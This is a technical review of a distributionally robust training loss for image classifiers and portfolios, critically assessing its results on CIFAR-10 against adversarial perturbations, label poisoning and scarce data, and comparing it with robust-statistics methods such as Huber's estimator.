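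Neither reason proves that $r>0$ reduces either term of Theorem 3.2. The gap between the HR training loss and the test loss cannot show whether it does, because a higher $r$ narrows that gap even if the network stays the same.

### Do hard or easy images cause the problem?

The KL term moves weight from easy images to hard ones, and researchers disagree about whether this should help. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) attributes robust overfitting to images with a low loss. Its remedy raises the loss on any image whose loss falls below a minimum, which works in the same direction as the KL weights.

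*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) concludes the opposite. It finds that successful remedies all avoid fitting hard images, and that methods that give these images more weight do not produce truly robust networks.

More recent evidence also suggests that hard images increase robust test error. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network got them wrong during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest reduced the robust test error from 48.2% to 46.6%, while removing the 10,000 easiest raised it to 50.3%. But removing the hardest images also raised the error on clean test images from 12.8% to 15.3%.

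They also found that the network began to fit the hard images at epoch 100, just when its robust test accuracy started to fall. The network could eventually classify all of the 5,000 hardest images correctly under attack if it trained on them, but got every one wrong if it did not. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation, although it partly follows from how they chose the images, since a network will probably fail on images that networks usually get wrong.

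The best number of images to remove varies with the data and the attack, so they propose keeping all the images and softening the labels. The harder an image is, the less probability the network has to give its label. This reduces the pressure to memorise hard images, whereas the KL term increases it.

The two views may be compatible. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) compares a remedy based on the view that high-loss images cause robust overfitting with one based on the view that low-loss images do, and both reduce it. KL weights also depend on the current loss, so a hard image's weight falls once the network has memorised it and its loss is low. The KL term may therefore speed up memorisation early on and limit it later. Nobody has established this, and the case for the KL term rests mainly on its measured results.

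### The CIFAR-10 replication

Bennouna and colleagues repeated Rice and colleagues' experiment with the pre-activation ResNet-18, a radius of 8/255 and 200 epochs. They compared the HR loss with PGD training and with TRADES, which adds a penalty for changing predictions under attack to the loss on clean images. The table gives robust test errors at the end of training and at the best point during training, and includes two versions of PGD training with a penalty on the network's weights.

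| Method | Final | Best | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with early stopping | 46.9% | 46.7% | 0.2 |
| PGD | 53.9% | 46.8% | 7.1 |
| PGD with a penalty on absolute weights (L1) | 53.0% | 48.6% | 4.4 |
| PGD with a penalty on squared weights (L2) | 55.2% | 46.4% | 8.8 |
| TRADES | 52.0% | 48.8% | 3.2 |
| HR | 49.6% | 47.8% | 1.8 |

The best errors in the two penalty rows differ from those published by Bennouna and colleagues, who evidently swapped them. They print 46.4% for L1 and 48.6% for L2, which would make both increases 6.6 points, but they list increases of 4.4 and 8.8. The table of Rice and colleagues has the two best errors the other way round, which matches the listed increases. That table also contains a mistake, repeating the final L2 error of 55.2% in the column for the increase. A fuller table in the appendix of the same paper gives the final L2 error as 51.4%. Both values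 are higher than the final error of HR.

HR has the lowest final error of the methods that train to the end, 4.3 points below PGD. Its test loss falls throughout training, whereas PGD's rises sharply after its low point. PGD's loss rises faster than its error rate because the network becomes more confident in its wrong answers. HR still shows some robust overfitting, since its error rises by 1.8 points.

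Early stopping has a lower error than HR, 46.9% against 49.6%. It also takes less time, because training can end soon after epoch 100. The early-stopping figures are identical to those of Rice and colleagues, so they probably come from their original experiment.

Bennouna and colleagues acknowledge that the best version of the PGD network beats the final HR network, but argue that this version might be hard to find in practice. The PGD curve is very steep around its lowest point, so stopping slightly too early or too late could hurt performance, especially with less data. This is plausible for a small data set, where few images can be spared for validation, but they do not test it. On CIFAR-10, a validation set of 1,000 images was enough to find a version within 0.2 points of the best. HR training normally requires validation data too, to choose $r$.

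### An independent comparison

*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies for PGD and HR training, each run three times with different random seeds. The next table converts these accuracies to average robust errors.

| Network and data | PGD final | PGD best | HR final | HR best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
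| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 54.8% | 47.1% | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.1% | 70.6% | 78.9% | 71.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 51.2% | 44.4% | 51.6% | 47.6% |

HR lowers the final error only in the first row, and by 2.2 points instead of 4.3. In the last row, the error rises less during training, but only because the best error is higher.

A stronger attack nearly eliminates the remaining advantage. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a 200-step PGD attack gives an error of 57.1% for PGD training and 54.7% for HR. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, gives 58.4% and 58.0%, a difference about as large as the variation between seeds. Much of HR's apparent gain therefore seems to come from images that have damaging perturbations PGD does not find. Bennouna and colleagues used only a 10-step PGD attack in their replication.

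Liu and colleagues had more success with a KL term in a different loss, based on a Wasserstein ball. Adding the term reduced the AutoAttack error from 57.2% to 55.9% and lowered the final PGD error in all three settings. But as the KL radius rose from 0 to 0.2, their method's error on clean images increased from 15.2% to 19.6%.

They prove a bound on the test loss with the same kind of covering number as before, and argue that this number is manageable because real images vary along relatively few dimensions, about 26 for CIFAR-10. But with $\delta=r=0.1$, the earlier formula would require about $5\times10^{19}$ images even for a 26-dimensional cube, so the bound cannot explain results obtained with 50,000 images.

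The two papers together contain seven comparisons of a method with and without a KL term, four using PGD training and three using the Wasserstein method. In all seven, the KL term raised the lowest error reached during training by 0.4 to 3.2 points, so developers who can stop at the right time would have done better without it. The KL term lowered the final error in five of the seven, so it is more useful when training has to run for a fixed number of epochs.

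## Results on images, medical records and stock returns

The robust overfitting experiments varied only the KL radius and used correctly labelled images. Bennouna and colleagues also tested the KL radius and the corruption fraction separately, each against the threat it addresses, and then tested the full HR loss against all three threats together. In a revision of the 2022 paper, they used the loss to choose stock portfolios.

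### One threat at a time

One experiment tested the KL term alone by training a ResNet-18 on random subsets of 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the CIFAR-10 training images (2,500 to 25,000). The labels were correct and the test images were not attacked. The radius $r$ ranged from 0 to 0.25 according to the paper's text, or to 0.2 according to its plot. Each combination of subset size and $r$ had ten trials. A higher $r$ reduced the test loss, especially when data were scarce.

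The published results show test losses in a plot but don't include error rates. A network can lower its cross-entropy without classifying more images correctly, by being less confident when it is wrong. Suppose two networks both get 30% of the images wrong. The first gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on the images it gets right and 0.001 on the others, while the second gives it 0.8 and 0.05. Their average losses are about 2.1 and 1.1.

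In the combined test, with a quarter of the data and 10% of the labels wrong, KL training reduced the mean error only from 28.8% to 28.4%, and its worst trial was a percentage point worse than that of ordinary training. Scarce data is never the only problem in this test, so the results don't show how much $r$ reduces the error rate in that case.

To test poisoning, Bennouna and colleagues changed up to 25% of the training labels to a random wrong class and compared $\alpha=0$, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, again with ten trials each. A positive $\alpha$ lowered the test loss, and the reduction was larger when more labels were wrong. It still helped at 25% wrong labels, where the theorem's guarantee did not apply because even the highest $\alpha$ was below the share of corrupted labels.

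The corruption fraction also reduces the error rate. In the combined test, total variation training, which uses only $\alpha$, lowered the error from 28.8% to 25.3% with a quarter of the data and 10% wrong labels. The reason isn't obvious, because the hardest image in each minibatch gets extra weight and will often be mislabelled. One possible explanation, which Bennouna and colleagues do not test, is that a confident network has a very high loss on a mislabelled image, so a training loss that depends heavily on the worst image discourages overconfidence.

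They also ran the two single-threat tests on MNIST, using a small network with two convolutional layers, and report that the results support the same conclusions. They give no MNIST results for combined threats. A separate evasion test was unnecessary because the HR loss with $\alpha=r=0$ is ordinary adversarial training.

### The combined test

The combined test has five settings, from clean data to all three threats at once. In settings with statistical error, each trial uses a random quarter of the CIFAR-10 training images. Poisoning changes 10% of the training labels at random, and evasion attacks the test images with ten steps of PGD within a Euclidean radius of 0.1. Bennouna and colleagues ran ten trials and chose each method's parameters by validation.

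One of the competing methods is deep partition aggregation (DPA), a defence against poisoning that Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020. It divides the training data into $k$ parts, trains one network on each part and lets the networks vote. Each training image affects only one vote. If 40 of 50 networks vote "cat" and 10 vote "dog", an attacker has to alter at least 15 training images to switch the 15 votes needed for a tie. To defend against evasion as well, Bennouna and colleagues trained each network with PGD.

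The next table shows mean error rates, with the worst of the ten trials in brackets where they report it.

| Method | All three | Less data, evasion | Less data, wrong labels | Evasion | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR | 36.6% (38.9%) | 33.0% (34.4%) | 25.3% (27.1%) | 18.5% | 9.0% |
| PGD | 40.6% (41.7%) | 33.8% (35.3%) | 30.1% (32.4%) | 20.2% | 10.6% |
| PGD with DPA | 45.2% (46.1%) | 47.1% (48.0%) | 37.0% (38.2%) | 27.8% | 18.6% |
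| TRADES | 49.7% (52.0%) | 43.3% (46.9%) | 32.6% (34.3%) | 32.8% | 13.9% |
| DPA | 49.6% (51.4%) | 50.3% (51.4%) | 35.4% (37.9%) | 39.2% | 15.6% |
| KL | 49.9% (54.7%) | 43.9% (50.5%) | 28.4% (31.5%) | 38.1% | 9.0% |
| Total variation | 50.6% (54.4%) | 43.9% (50.5%) | 25.3% (27.1%) | 40.8% | 9.8% |
| Ordinary training | 52.2% (55.5%) | 43.9% (50.5%) | 28.8% (30.5%) | 35.4% | 9.4% |

With all three threats present, HR has the lowest mean error, 4.0 points below PGD and 15.6 points below ordinary training. The error in HR's worst trial, 38.9%, is also below PGD's mean.

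HR only ties with one of its own special cases in two of the five settings, although Bennouna and colleagues write that it significantly surpasses the other methods in every setting. On clean data it has the same error as KL, and with less data and wrong labels it has the same mean and worst error as total variation. The HR search includes both methods, so it may have selected them. On clean data, HR's lead over ordinary training is 0.4 points, which is small because an error rate of 9% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.3 points.

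### Where HR's lead comes from

PGD with DPA is the only competitor meant to handle both evasion and poisoning, but it does worse than PGD alone in every setting. DPA alone should protect against wrong labels, but when labels are wrong its error is 35.4%, compared with 28.8% for ordinary training.

This is a poor setting for DPA. With 12,500 images and $k=50$, each network trains on at most 250 images, about 25 of them with wrong labels. The voting guarantee covers at most about 25 altered images in total, because 25 changed votes could tie even a unanimous vote of 50. Random flips across the whole data set affect far more images. Bennouna and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 50 parts, and didn't try more because the parts would have been too small. DPA's guarantee is useful when an attacker can alter only a few images, which this test doesn't measure.

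PGD is therefore the more informative comparison. HR leads it by 4.8 points with less data and wrong labels, and by 4.0 with all three threats, but by only 0.8 with less data and evasion. The KL term is meant to correct for scarce data, so it should help most in that last setting. The pattern suggests that $\alpha$ provides most of the benefit. Bennouna and colleagues do not report which parameters validation selected, or the results of HR with $r=0$ and the other two parameters positive, so this is a guess.

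The table also omits standard deviations, but we can estimate them roughly from the worst trials. If the ten error rates are approximately normal, the highest should be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The standard error of HR's lead over PGD is then about half a point with all three threats, and slightly less with scarce data and evasion. The 4.0-point lead is far too large to be due to chance, but the 0.8-point lead could be.

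Validation evidently did not always find the best available setting. PGD's parameter search includes $\epsilon=0$, which is ordinary training, yet PGD has a higher error on clean data than ordinary training does. KL and total variation training could also have reduced to ordinary training, but under evasion with the full data they do 2.7 and 5.4 points worse than it. Validation may have missed better settings because the validation images were not attacked, but Bennouna and colleagues do not say whether they were.

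### How often the bound held

For combined evasion and poisoning attacks, Bennouna and colleagues compared the loss each method minimises in training with its loss on the attacked test images. HR had the lowest test loss and the least variation between trials. They write that its training loss was an upper bound on its test loss "with high probability", and that this did not hold for the other methods. They do not say in how many trials the bound held.

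Ten trials are too few to show that the bound holds with very high probability. If it held in all ten, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the failure rate is below 5% would take 59 trials without a failure.

The comparison also favours the bound because 10% of the training labels are wrong, while all the test labels are correct. A network that learns the right classes and ignores the wrong labels therefore has a higher average loss in training than on the test images, even without a worst-case calculation. The other methods probably failed because they memorised many of the wrong labels, which lowers the training loss. HR's success is a good sign that it memorises less, but weaker evidence that the ambiguity set has the right size.

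### How demanding the test was

Random label flips are a mild form of poisoning. If 10% of the cat pictures have random wrong labels, the other 90% are still labeled "cat", and each wrong label appears on only about 1% of the pictures. A network that learns the most common label for each kind of picture will be right.

An attacker with the same budget could do much more damage. A random quarter of CIFAR-10 contains about 1,250 pictures of each class, and changing 10% of the labels means changing 1,250, so the attacker could relabel nearly every cat as a dog. The network would then get almost all cats wrong, adding up to ten percentage points to the overall error rate. No training loss could prevent this, because the data would contain almost no correctly labelled cats. The developers could still learn from an exact HR loss with a suitable $\alpha$ that the test loss might be high, given enough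 data for its guarantee to apply.

The test includes no altered training images either, so it provides no evidence about backdoor attacks.

The evasion attack is also limited. Its Euclidean radius of 0.1 is much smaller than the usual 8/255 per pixel, though it is enough to raise the error of ordinary training from 9.4% to 35.4%. Training and testing also use the same ten-step attack, with the oversized steps described earlier, so a network could learn to resist this attack and still fail against a better one. This is a concern for HR because AutoAttack removed most of its advantage over PGD in the independent overfitting comparison.

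Bennouna and colleagues tried 64 parameter settings for HR, 12 for PGD with DPA, 8 for TRADES, 4 each for PGD, KL and total variation, and 3 for DPA. Part of this difference is fair, because HR has three parameters and searching over them takes more computing time. But trying more settings also gives more chances to find a network that does well by luck. Suppose all settings were equally good, the true error rates of individual networks varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the limited number of validation images added 0.8 points of noise to the validation error. Choosing from 64 networks would then give a test error about 0.35 points lower, on average, than choosing from 4. This could explain nearly half of HR's lead with less data and evasion, but less than a tenth of its lead with all three threats.

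The choice of competing methods probably matters more. Training lasted 300 epochs, which is long enough for a network to memorise wrong labels, but the comparison does not include PGD with early stopping, even though early stopping beat HR in the overfitting experiment. It also leaves out losses designed for noisy labels, such as the generalised cross-entropy of Zhang and Sabuncu, which Bennouna and colleagues cite.

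### What a stronger test would contain

Current work on evasion tests defences with several attacks. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Its attacks include PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps, AutoAttack, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which tries to raise the score of a wrong label above that of the correct one. On CIFAR-100, one defence has an error rate of 66.9% under 10-step PGD, 67.6% under 50-step PGD and 72.0% under AutoAttack. Running PGD for longer finds few additional mistakes, so a stronger test needs other kinds of attack.

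A stronger attack can also shrink one defence's lead over another. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (2024) proposes a method that beats the same defence on CIFAR-10 by 2.6 points under 10-step PGD, but by only 1.3 points under AutoAttack. If HR's lead of 4.0 points shrank by the same proportion, it would still be about 2 points.

Model selection should also include the attack. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) attacked 1,024 validation images with 20-step PGD and kept the network that did best on them, partly to limit robust overfitting. If developers do not know what kind of change to expect, they can test many. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tests twelve kinds of attack, including colour changes, artificial snow and elastic distortion. It reports the average accuracy and the "union" accuracy,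 which counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. HR training with a norm ball offers no guarantee against most of these changes.

A new version of the combined test could keep the basic design of Bennouna and colleagues and make these changes:

1. Use AutoAttack on the test images, with a radius of 8/255 per pixel as well as the original Euclidean radius of 0.1.
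2. Add poisoning that targets one class, and backdoor triggers, while keeping the random flips for comparison.
3. Give each method the same number of training runs. PGD could use its additional runs to tune weight decay, the learning rate and the stopping time.
4. Include PGD with early stopping and a loss designed for noisy labels. Combining the two would be a cheap and fairly strong competitor.
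5. Train HR with each parameter set to zero in turn, and report the selected values. This would show whether the KL term adds anything once $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ are positive.
6. Choose parameters on attacked validation images with hand-checked labels, and repeat the selection with uncorrected labels to see how much the checking matters.
7. Recompute the HR loss after training, as described earlier, and count how often it exceeds the test loss in at least 59 trials.

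This would take a lot of compute with 64 runs per method. A smaller grid around the values in the threat model would make it feasible and be closer to how most developers would use the loss.

It is unclear whether anyone outside the original group has repeated the combined test. The independent comparison by Liu, Wang and colleagues covered robust overfitting but not wrong labels. The software seems to have few users. The open-source package index ecosyste.ms lists 112 downloads in a month, 16 GitHub stars and no forks for *hr-neural-networks*. These counts do not include people who use the HR loss through the *dro* package.

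### Healthcare data

In the abstract of the 2025 version of their theoretical paper, Bennouna and colleagues describe a second application to neural networks. They trained networks on healthcare data and studied robustness and generalisation under noise, labelling errors and scarce data, alongside several benchmarks.

These problems correspond to $\mathcal N$, $\alpha$ and $r$, so the study could be a useful check on the CIFAR-10 results. But the abstract contains no results and does not name the data set or the benchmarks. "Healthcare data" could mean patient records, scans or something else.

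### Stock portfolios

The portfolio study applies the HR loss to a problem where a solver can compute it exactly. Bennouna and colleagues describe the data as 100 arbitrary stocks from the S&P 500, although their appendix lists several hundred. Each data point $\xi$ contains each stock's return over the previous 30 trading days. The portfolio $x$ gives the share of money in each stock, without borrowing or short selling, and the loss is the negative of the portfolio's return.

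The perturbation set allows the returns to change by a total of $\epsilon$ across all stocks. The worst change lowers the return of the largest holding by the full amount, so the inflated loss is

$$-x^\top\xi+\epsilon\max_a x_a.$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$, this adds 10 percentage points to the loss if all the money is in one stock, but 0.1 points if it is spread evenly over 100 stocks. Protecting against noise therefore encourages diversification.

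The data space contains only returns within $\epsilon$ of those observed in training. The largest possible loss is then the highest inflated loss in the training data, so there is no need to search for it or estimate it from a minibatch. However, this restriction leaves the portfolio unprotected against a market crash much worse than any in the training period.

Two of the four competitors, type-1 Wasserstein DRO and KL-DRO, use the ambiguity sets described earlier. The other two are Markowitz's method, which penalises the variance of the returns, and mean-CVaR, which penalises the average loss in the worst 20% of cases. Each method had 2,000 parameter settings.

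In one experiment, Bennouna and colleagues trained every version on 90 trading days up to October 10, 2022 and tested it on the next 60. They plotted the return and risk of all 10,000 portfolios. For almost every level of risk, whether measured by standard deviation or by CVaR, the best HR portfolio had a higher return than the best portfolio of any other method.

Nobody could have picked those portfolios in advance, because the plot uses test results. HR also has an advantage in this comparison because its three parameters produce a wider variety of portfolios than a single parameter does. Bennouna and colleagues acknowledge that HR does worse than the other methods with some parameter settings.

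They therefore ran ten more trials on data from May 2021 to December 2022, choosing each method's parameters by validation. In each trial, they trained each method on the first 72 days of a 90-day period, selected the parameters with the highest return over the remaining 18, and retrained on all 90 before the 60-day test. The table shows averages over the ten trials. CVaR here is the average return in the worst 20% of cases, so a value closer to zero is better.

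| Method | Return | CVaR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR | +0.95% | −11.66% | 10.41% |
| Mean-CVaR | +0.15% | −11.53% | 9.53% |
| Wasserstein | −0.08% | −11.26% | 9.25% |
| Markowitz | −0.77% | −12.57% | 9.56% |
| KL | −1.09% | −14.02% | 10.40% |

HR has the highest return, but also the highest standard deviation, slightly above KL's. The Wasserstein method has the lowest risk by both measures. Whether HR offers the best balance depends on how much risk an investor will accept for an extra percentage point of return.

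The differences in return are small compared with the noise. The test periods total about 330 trading days, or eleven separate periods of 30 days. If each period's return has a standard deviation of about 10% and the returns are independent, their average has a standard error of about 3 points. Differences between portfolios are less noisy because the portfolios tend to rise and fall together. But even with a correlation of 0.9, HR's lead of 0.80 points over mean-CVaR would have a standard error of about 1.4 points.

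The 30-day returns also overlap. The return recorded on the first test day depends on 29 days of prices from before the test, and an investor could have earned it only by buying the portfolio before training ended. Only about half of the 60 test returns use prices from the test period alone. The problem is worse in validation, where each of the 18 returns includes at least 12 days of prices from the earlier period. Bennouna and colleagues mention no gap between the periods that would prevent this.

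The guarantee also does not apply here, because it assumes independent data points and these returns overlap. Ninety consecutive 30-day returns span about 120 trading days, which is only enough for four returns that do not overlap. Bennouna and colleagues do not expect market changes to fit their model of noise and corruption exactly, and present the study as a test of whether the HR loss is flexible enough to help anyway.

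The parameter ranges put KL-DRO at a disadvantage. Its radius ranged from 0.1 to 1,000, while HR could also use $r=0$. At $r=0.1$, the variance approximation already gives a substantial penalty of about 0.45 standard deviations of the loss. Half of the KL settings had a radius of 10 or more, where the KL loss nearly equals the worst loss in the data space, so raising $r$ further changes very little. KL-DRO might have done better with smaller radii, so its last place is weak evidence about the value of adding an LP ball.

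The study also lacks a portfolio with equal amounts in every stock, which needs no training and would have shown whether any of the methods were worth using. Bennouna and colleagues don't mention trading costs either. In the abstract of this revision, they claim a significantly better trade-off between risk and return, but in their 2025 abstract they drop that claim and describe the study as an analysis of the trade-off under severe distribution shift.

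## Choosing between this loss and other defences

Methods from robust statistics usually remove or downweight suspicious points, while the HR loss gives more weight to points with a high loss, even though some of them may be poisoned.

### One doubtful label

Suppose a data set contains ten dark photographs that the model cannot tell apart. Nine are labelled "panda" and one is labelled "dog". The model gives all ten the same probability $p$ of showing a panda, and the developers keep $p$ between 0.01 and 0.99 so that the loss is bounded. There are no perturbations, and every possible data point is a photograph of this kind with one of the two labels.

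Ordinary training gives $p=0.9$, the share of "panda" labels. Trimming, a common method in robust statistics, drops the tenth of the points with the highest loss. Here that is the "dog" photograph, and the best fit to the rest is $p=0.99$. The HR loss with $\alpha=0.1$ and $r=0$ keeps the "dog" photograph and replaces one "panda" photograph with the worst possible point, a second "dog", so the best $p$ is 0.8. A KL radius of 0.05 raises the weight on "dog" further, to about 34%, which is more than three times the doubtful label's original 10%, and the best $p$ falls to 0.66.

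The test loss of each model depends on how many such photographs really show dogs.

| True share of dogs | Trimming ($p=0.99$) | Ordinary training ($p=0.9$) | HR, $r=0$ ($p=0.8$) | HR, $r=0.05$ ($p=0.66$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 34% | 1.57 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

If the odd label is a mistake, the first row applies and trimming is by far the best method. If an attacker instead relabelled a dog as a panda, two of the ten photographs show dogs and trimming has the highest loss. The KL radius allows for the error from sampling only ten photographs, and the last row gives the largest share of dogs within that radius.

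The ten labels don't show which row is the true one. Bennouna and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection from robust statistics. They argue that outliers can be soundly identified only if the clean distribution meets structural conditions, such as normality or bounded variance. They assume no such conditions, so in their setting "there is also no concept of statistical outlier".

One way to settle the example is to assume that photographs that look alike always show the same animal. With at most one wrong label, all ten must then be pandas. This assumption is reasonable for clear photographs of common animals, but not for medical scans on which experts often disagree.

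The reply justifies the HR loss as an upper bound, but it does not show that minimising this bound gives the most accurate model on the data developers are likely to encounter. Developers who have good reason to think that most odd labels are mistakes will lose accuracy by preparing for the other rows.

### Best cases and mixed approaches

Trimming can also be interpreted as DRO with the best case in place of the worst. Kuhn and colleagues note that choosing a model by its lowest average loss over an ambiguity set recovers many estimators from robust statistics. With a total variation ball, the best case replaces the highest share $\alpha$ of the losses with the lowest possible loss. If that lowest loss is the same for every model, this method is equivalent to trimming.

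This explains how the two approaches are related but gives no separate reason to trust the optimistic one. A best-case loss is not an upper bound on anything the developers want to limit. Chan and colleagues object that its supporters justify it by comparing it with established methods instead of deriving its protection from first principles.

DORO, a framework from 2021, combines both ideas. For every way to discard a share $\epsilon$ of the training data, it calculates the worst-case loss over an f-divergence ball around the remaining data, then takes the lowest result. In the example, it would discard the "dog" photograph first, so the reweighting could not amplify it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* points out that the theory covers the exact minimiser of this loss, but the proposed algorithm has no bound on its error or running time.

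### The smallest valid confidence set

Chan and colleagues ask whether the HR approach is pessimistic because of its ambiguity set or because it assumes so little about the clean data. They study confidence sets, which are rules that turn a sample into a set of possible clean distributions. A rule is valid if the probability that its set misses the true distribution falls faster than $e^{-rn}$, whatever an attacker does to a share $\alpha$ of the data source.

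Their candidate is the set

$$\{P:\ \text{some } Q \text{ has } \mathrm{KL}(D_n,Q)\le r \text{ and } \mathrm{TV}(Q,P)\le\alpha\}.$$

This is the set with $\mathcal N=\{0\}$ for oblivious adversaries, who corrupt the source before sampling. It does not protect against evasion. Theorem 2.7 shows that every valid rule whose output changes continuously with the data must include all of this set.

To see why, suppose a rule leaves out some $P$ in the set. An attacker can turn the clean distribution $P$ into a corrupted source $Q$ that is within KL radius $r$ of the data. The probability that $Q$ produces samples closely resembling the data falls no faster than $e^{-rn}$. Because the rule is continuous, it leaves out $P$ for these samples too, so it excludes the true distribution too often.

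The set may not be valid when the data are continuous, for the same reason that a plain KL ball fails. Chan and colleagues fix this by letting the sample move within a small LP distance $\delta$ before applying the KL limit. As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, the enlarged set approaches the original one. The description "smallest valid set" is therefore accurate when there are finitely many possible data points, but only in the limit when the data are continuous.

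### What a known bell curve adds

A parametric assumption limits the clean distribution to a family described by a few numbers. Chan and colleagues consider one-dimensional measurements whose distribution has a known symmetric, log-concave shape, such as that of a normal distribution with variance 1, but an unknown centre $\theta$. The KL and total variation set can then exclude every distribution outside the family, including those that put 5% of their mass at a single distant point.

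The classical method for this problem is Peter Huber's estimator. In the normal case, each measurement pulls the estimate towards itself in proportion to its distance, but only up to a maximum pull. The estimate is the point where the pulls balance. Take the measurements $-1$, 0, 0, 1 and 100, with a maximum pull equal to that of a point one unit away. Their mean is 20, but Huber's estimate $\theta$ solves

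$$-1-\theta-\theta+(1-\theta)+1=0,$$

which gives $\theta=1/3$. Changing 100 to 1,000 leaves it there.

Chan and colleagues prove that the KL and total variation set never has a larger radius than a valid fixed-width interval around Huber's estimate. The two radii are equal for the least favourable data, but the set can still be smaller. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $r=0.43$, Huber's interval for such data runs from $-2$ to 2, while the set contains only the values from $-2$ to $-0.83$ and from 0.83 to 2, because a centre near zero would fit the data badly.

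The next table compares the two methods' radii, in standard deviations, for normal data with $\alpha=0.1$. The middle column is the radius that Huber's interval needs, and the last is the largest radius that the KL and total variation set can approach as the sample grows.

| KL radius $r$ | Huber's interval | KL and total variation set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.48 |
| 0.9 | No finite radius is enough | 2.27 |

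The difference appears only for very strict guarantees. With 100 measurements, $r=0.05$ corresponds to a failure probability of roughly $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, while $r=0.4$ corresponds to about four in a billion billion. For most purposes, Huber's estimator therefore loses little and is much easier to compute. The parametric set can consist of separate pieces, as in the example, and Chan and colleagues describe it as generally intractable.

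Two simpler estimators are optimal in extreme cases. For normal data, the mean gives the smallest worst-case interval when $\alpha=0$, and the median does when corruption is possible but the developers only need the failure probability to approach zero, however slowly.

These results support the reply of Bennouna and colleagues. When the shape of the clean distribution is known, the worst-case approach no longer has to treat a distant point as a plausible sign of many more like it. But the comparison with Huber covers only a single number whose distribution has a known shape. Nobody has a comparable formula for the distribution of photographs, so the comparison does not provide a less pessimistic loss for training an image classifier.

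### Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO

In *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023) assume that the clean data have limited variance in every direction, which is weaker than assuming they follow a bell curve. They use this assumption to protect against small average shifts and a fraction $\epsilon$ of outliers at the same time.

They first modify the Wasserstein distance so that a few points cannot dominate it:

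$$W_1^{\epsilon}(P,Q)=\inf_{\mathrm{TV}(P',P)\le\epsilon}W_1(P',Q).$$

If one of ten measurements changes from 0 to 100, the ordinary distance $W_1$ between the original and changed samples is 10. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the modified distance is zero. The ambiguity set contains every distribution that is within modified distance $\rho$ of the training data and, after suitable scaling, has variance at most 1 in every direction.

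Without the variance limit, the set would be nearly useless for many losses, because a candidate distribution could put 5% of its mass a million units away and still be within distance zero. With the limit, 5% of the mass in one dimension can be at most about 4.6 standard deviations from the rest, and moving it back is a Wasserstein distance of about 0.23. That Wasserstein distance grows in proportion to $\sqrt\epsilon$ for small $\epsilon$, and to $\sqrt{d\epsilon}$ in $d$ dimensions, because each direction can add its own variance.

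Nietert and colleagues use this to bound the excess risk, which is the chosen model's clean loss minus that of the best available model. Their argument for $W_1$ has three parts.

1. The clean distribution is in the ambiguity set, so the chosen model's clean loss is at most its worst-case loss.
2. Training minimises the worst-case loss, so the chosen model's worst-case loss is at most that of the best model.
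3. If the best model's loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, its worst-case loss exceeds its clean loss by at most $L$ times the largest $W_1$ distance from the clean distribution to another member of the set.

That largest distance is of order $\rho+\sqrt{d\epsilon}$, so the excess risk is at most of order

$$L\big(\rho+\sqrt{d\epsilon}\big).$$

They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. For an image of 3,072 numbers and $\epsilon=0.05$, $\sqrt{d\epsilon}$ is about 12 standard deviations, which is too large to be reassuring. The bound is better if the clean data have thin tails like those of a normal distribution, or if the best model depends on the data only through $k$ linear combinations of the inputs, in which case $\sqrt{k\epsilon}$ replaces $\sqrt{d\epsilon}$.

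The HR guarantee bounds the test loss itself. An excess-risk bound limits how much worse the chosen model's loss can be than the best model's. The best model's clean loss is unknown and the published rate omits a constant factor, so the excess-risk bound is more useful for choosing a training method than for certifying a finished model.

The radius $\rho$ has to be large enough to cover sampling error. The typical $W_1$ distance between a sample and the distribution it came from shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$ for $d\ge3$, so in ten dimensions halving it takes 1,024 times as much data. Nietert and colleagues note that a much smaller radius is sometimes enough, under further conditions that may be hard to check. The finite-sample guarantee for the HR loss has a similar weakness in high dimensions.

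### Which points does it ignore?

To make the problem computable, Nietert and colleagues first estimate the centre $z_0$ of the clean data with a trimmed mean. They then replace the variance limit with a limit $\sigma^2$ on the average squared distance from $z_0$. With a slightly modified distance, the worst-case loss becomes

$$\min_{\lambda_1,\lambda_2\ge0}\ \lambda_1\sigma^2+\lambda_2\rho+\mathrm{CVaR}^{\epsilon}\Big(\max_{\xi}\ \ell(\theta,\xi)-\lambda_1\lVert\xi-z_0\rVert^2-\lambda_2\lVert\xi-Z\rVert\Big).$$

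CVaR again averages the highest fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the values, so this method, like the HR loss, leaves out the points that look easiest. The HR loss moves their weight to the worst point in the data space, whereas this method spreads it over the remaining points. The term with $\lambda_1$ penalises any worst-case point far from the centre, so this method, unlike the HR loss, does not require a bounded loss.

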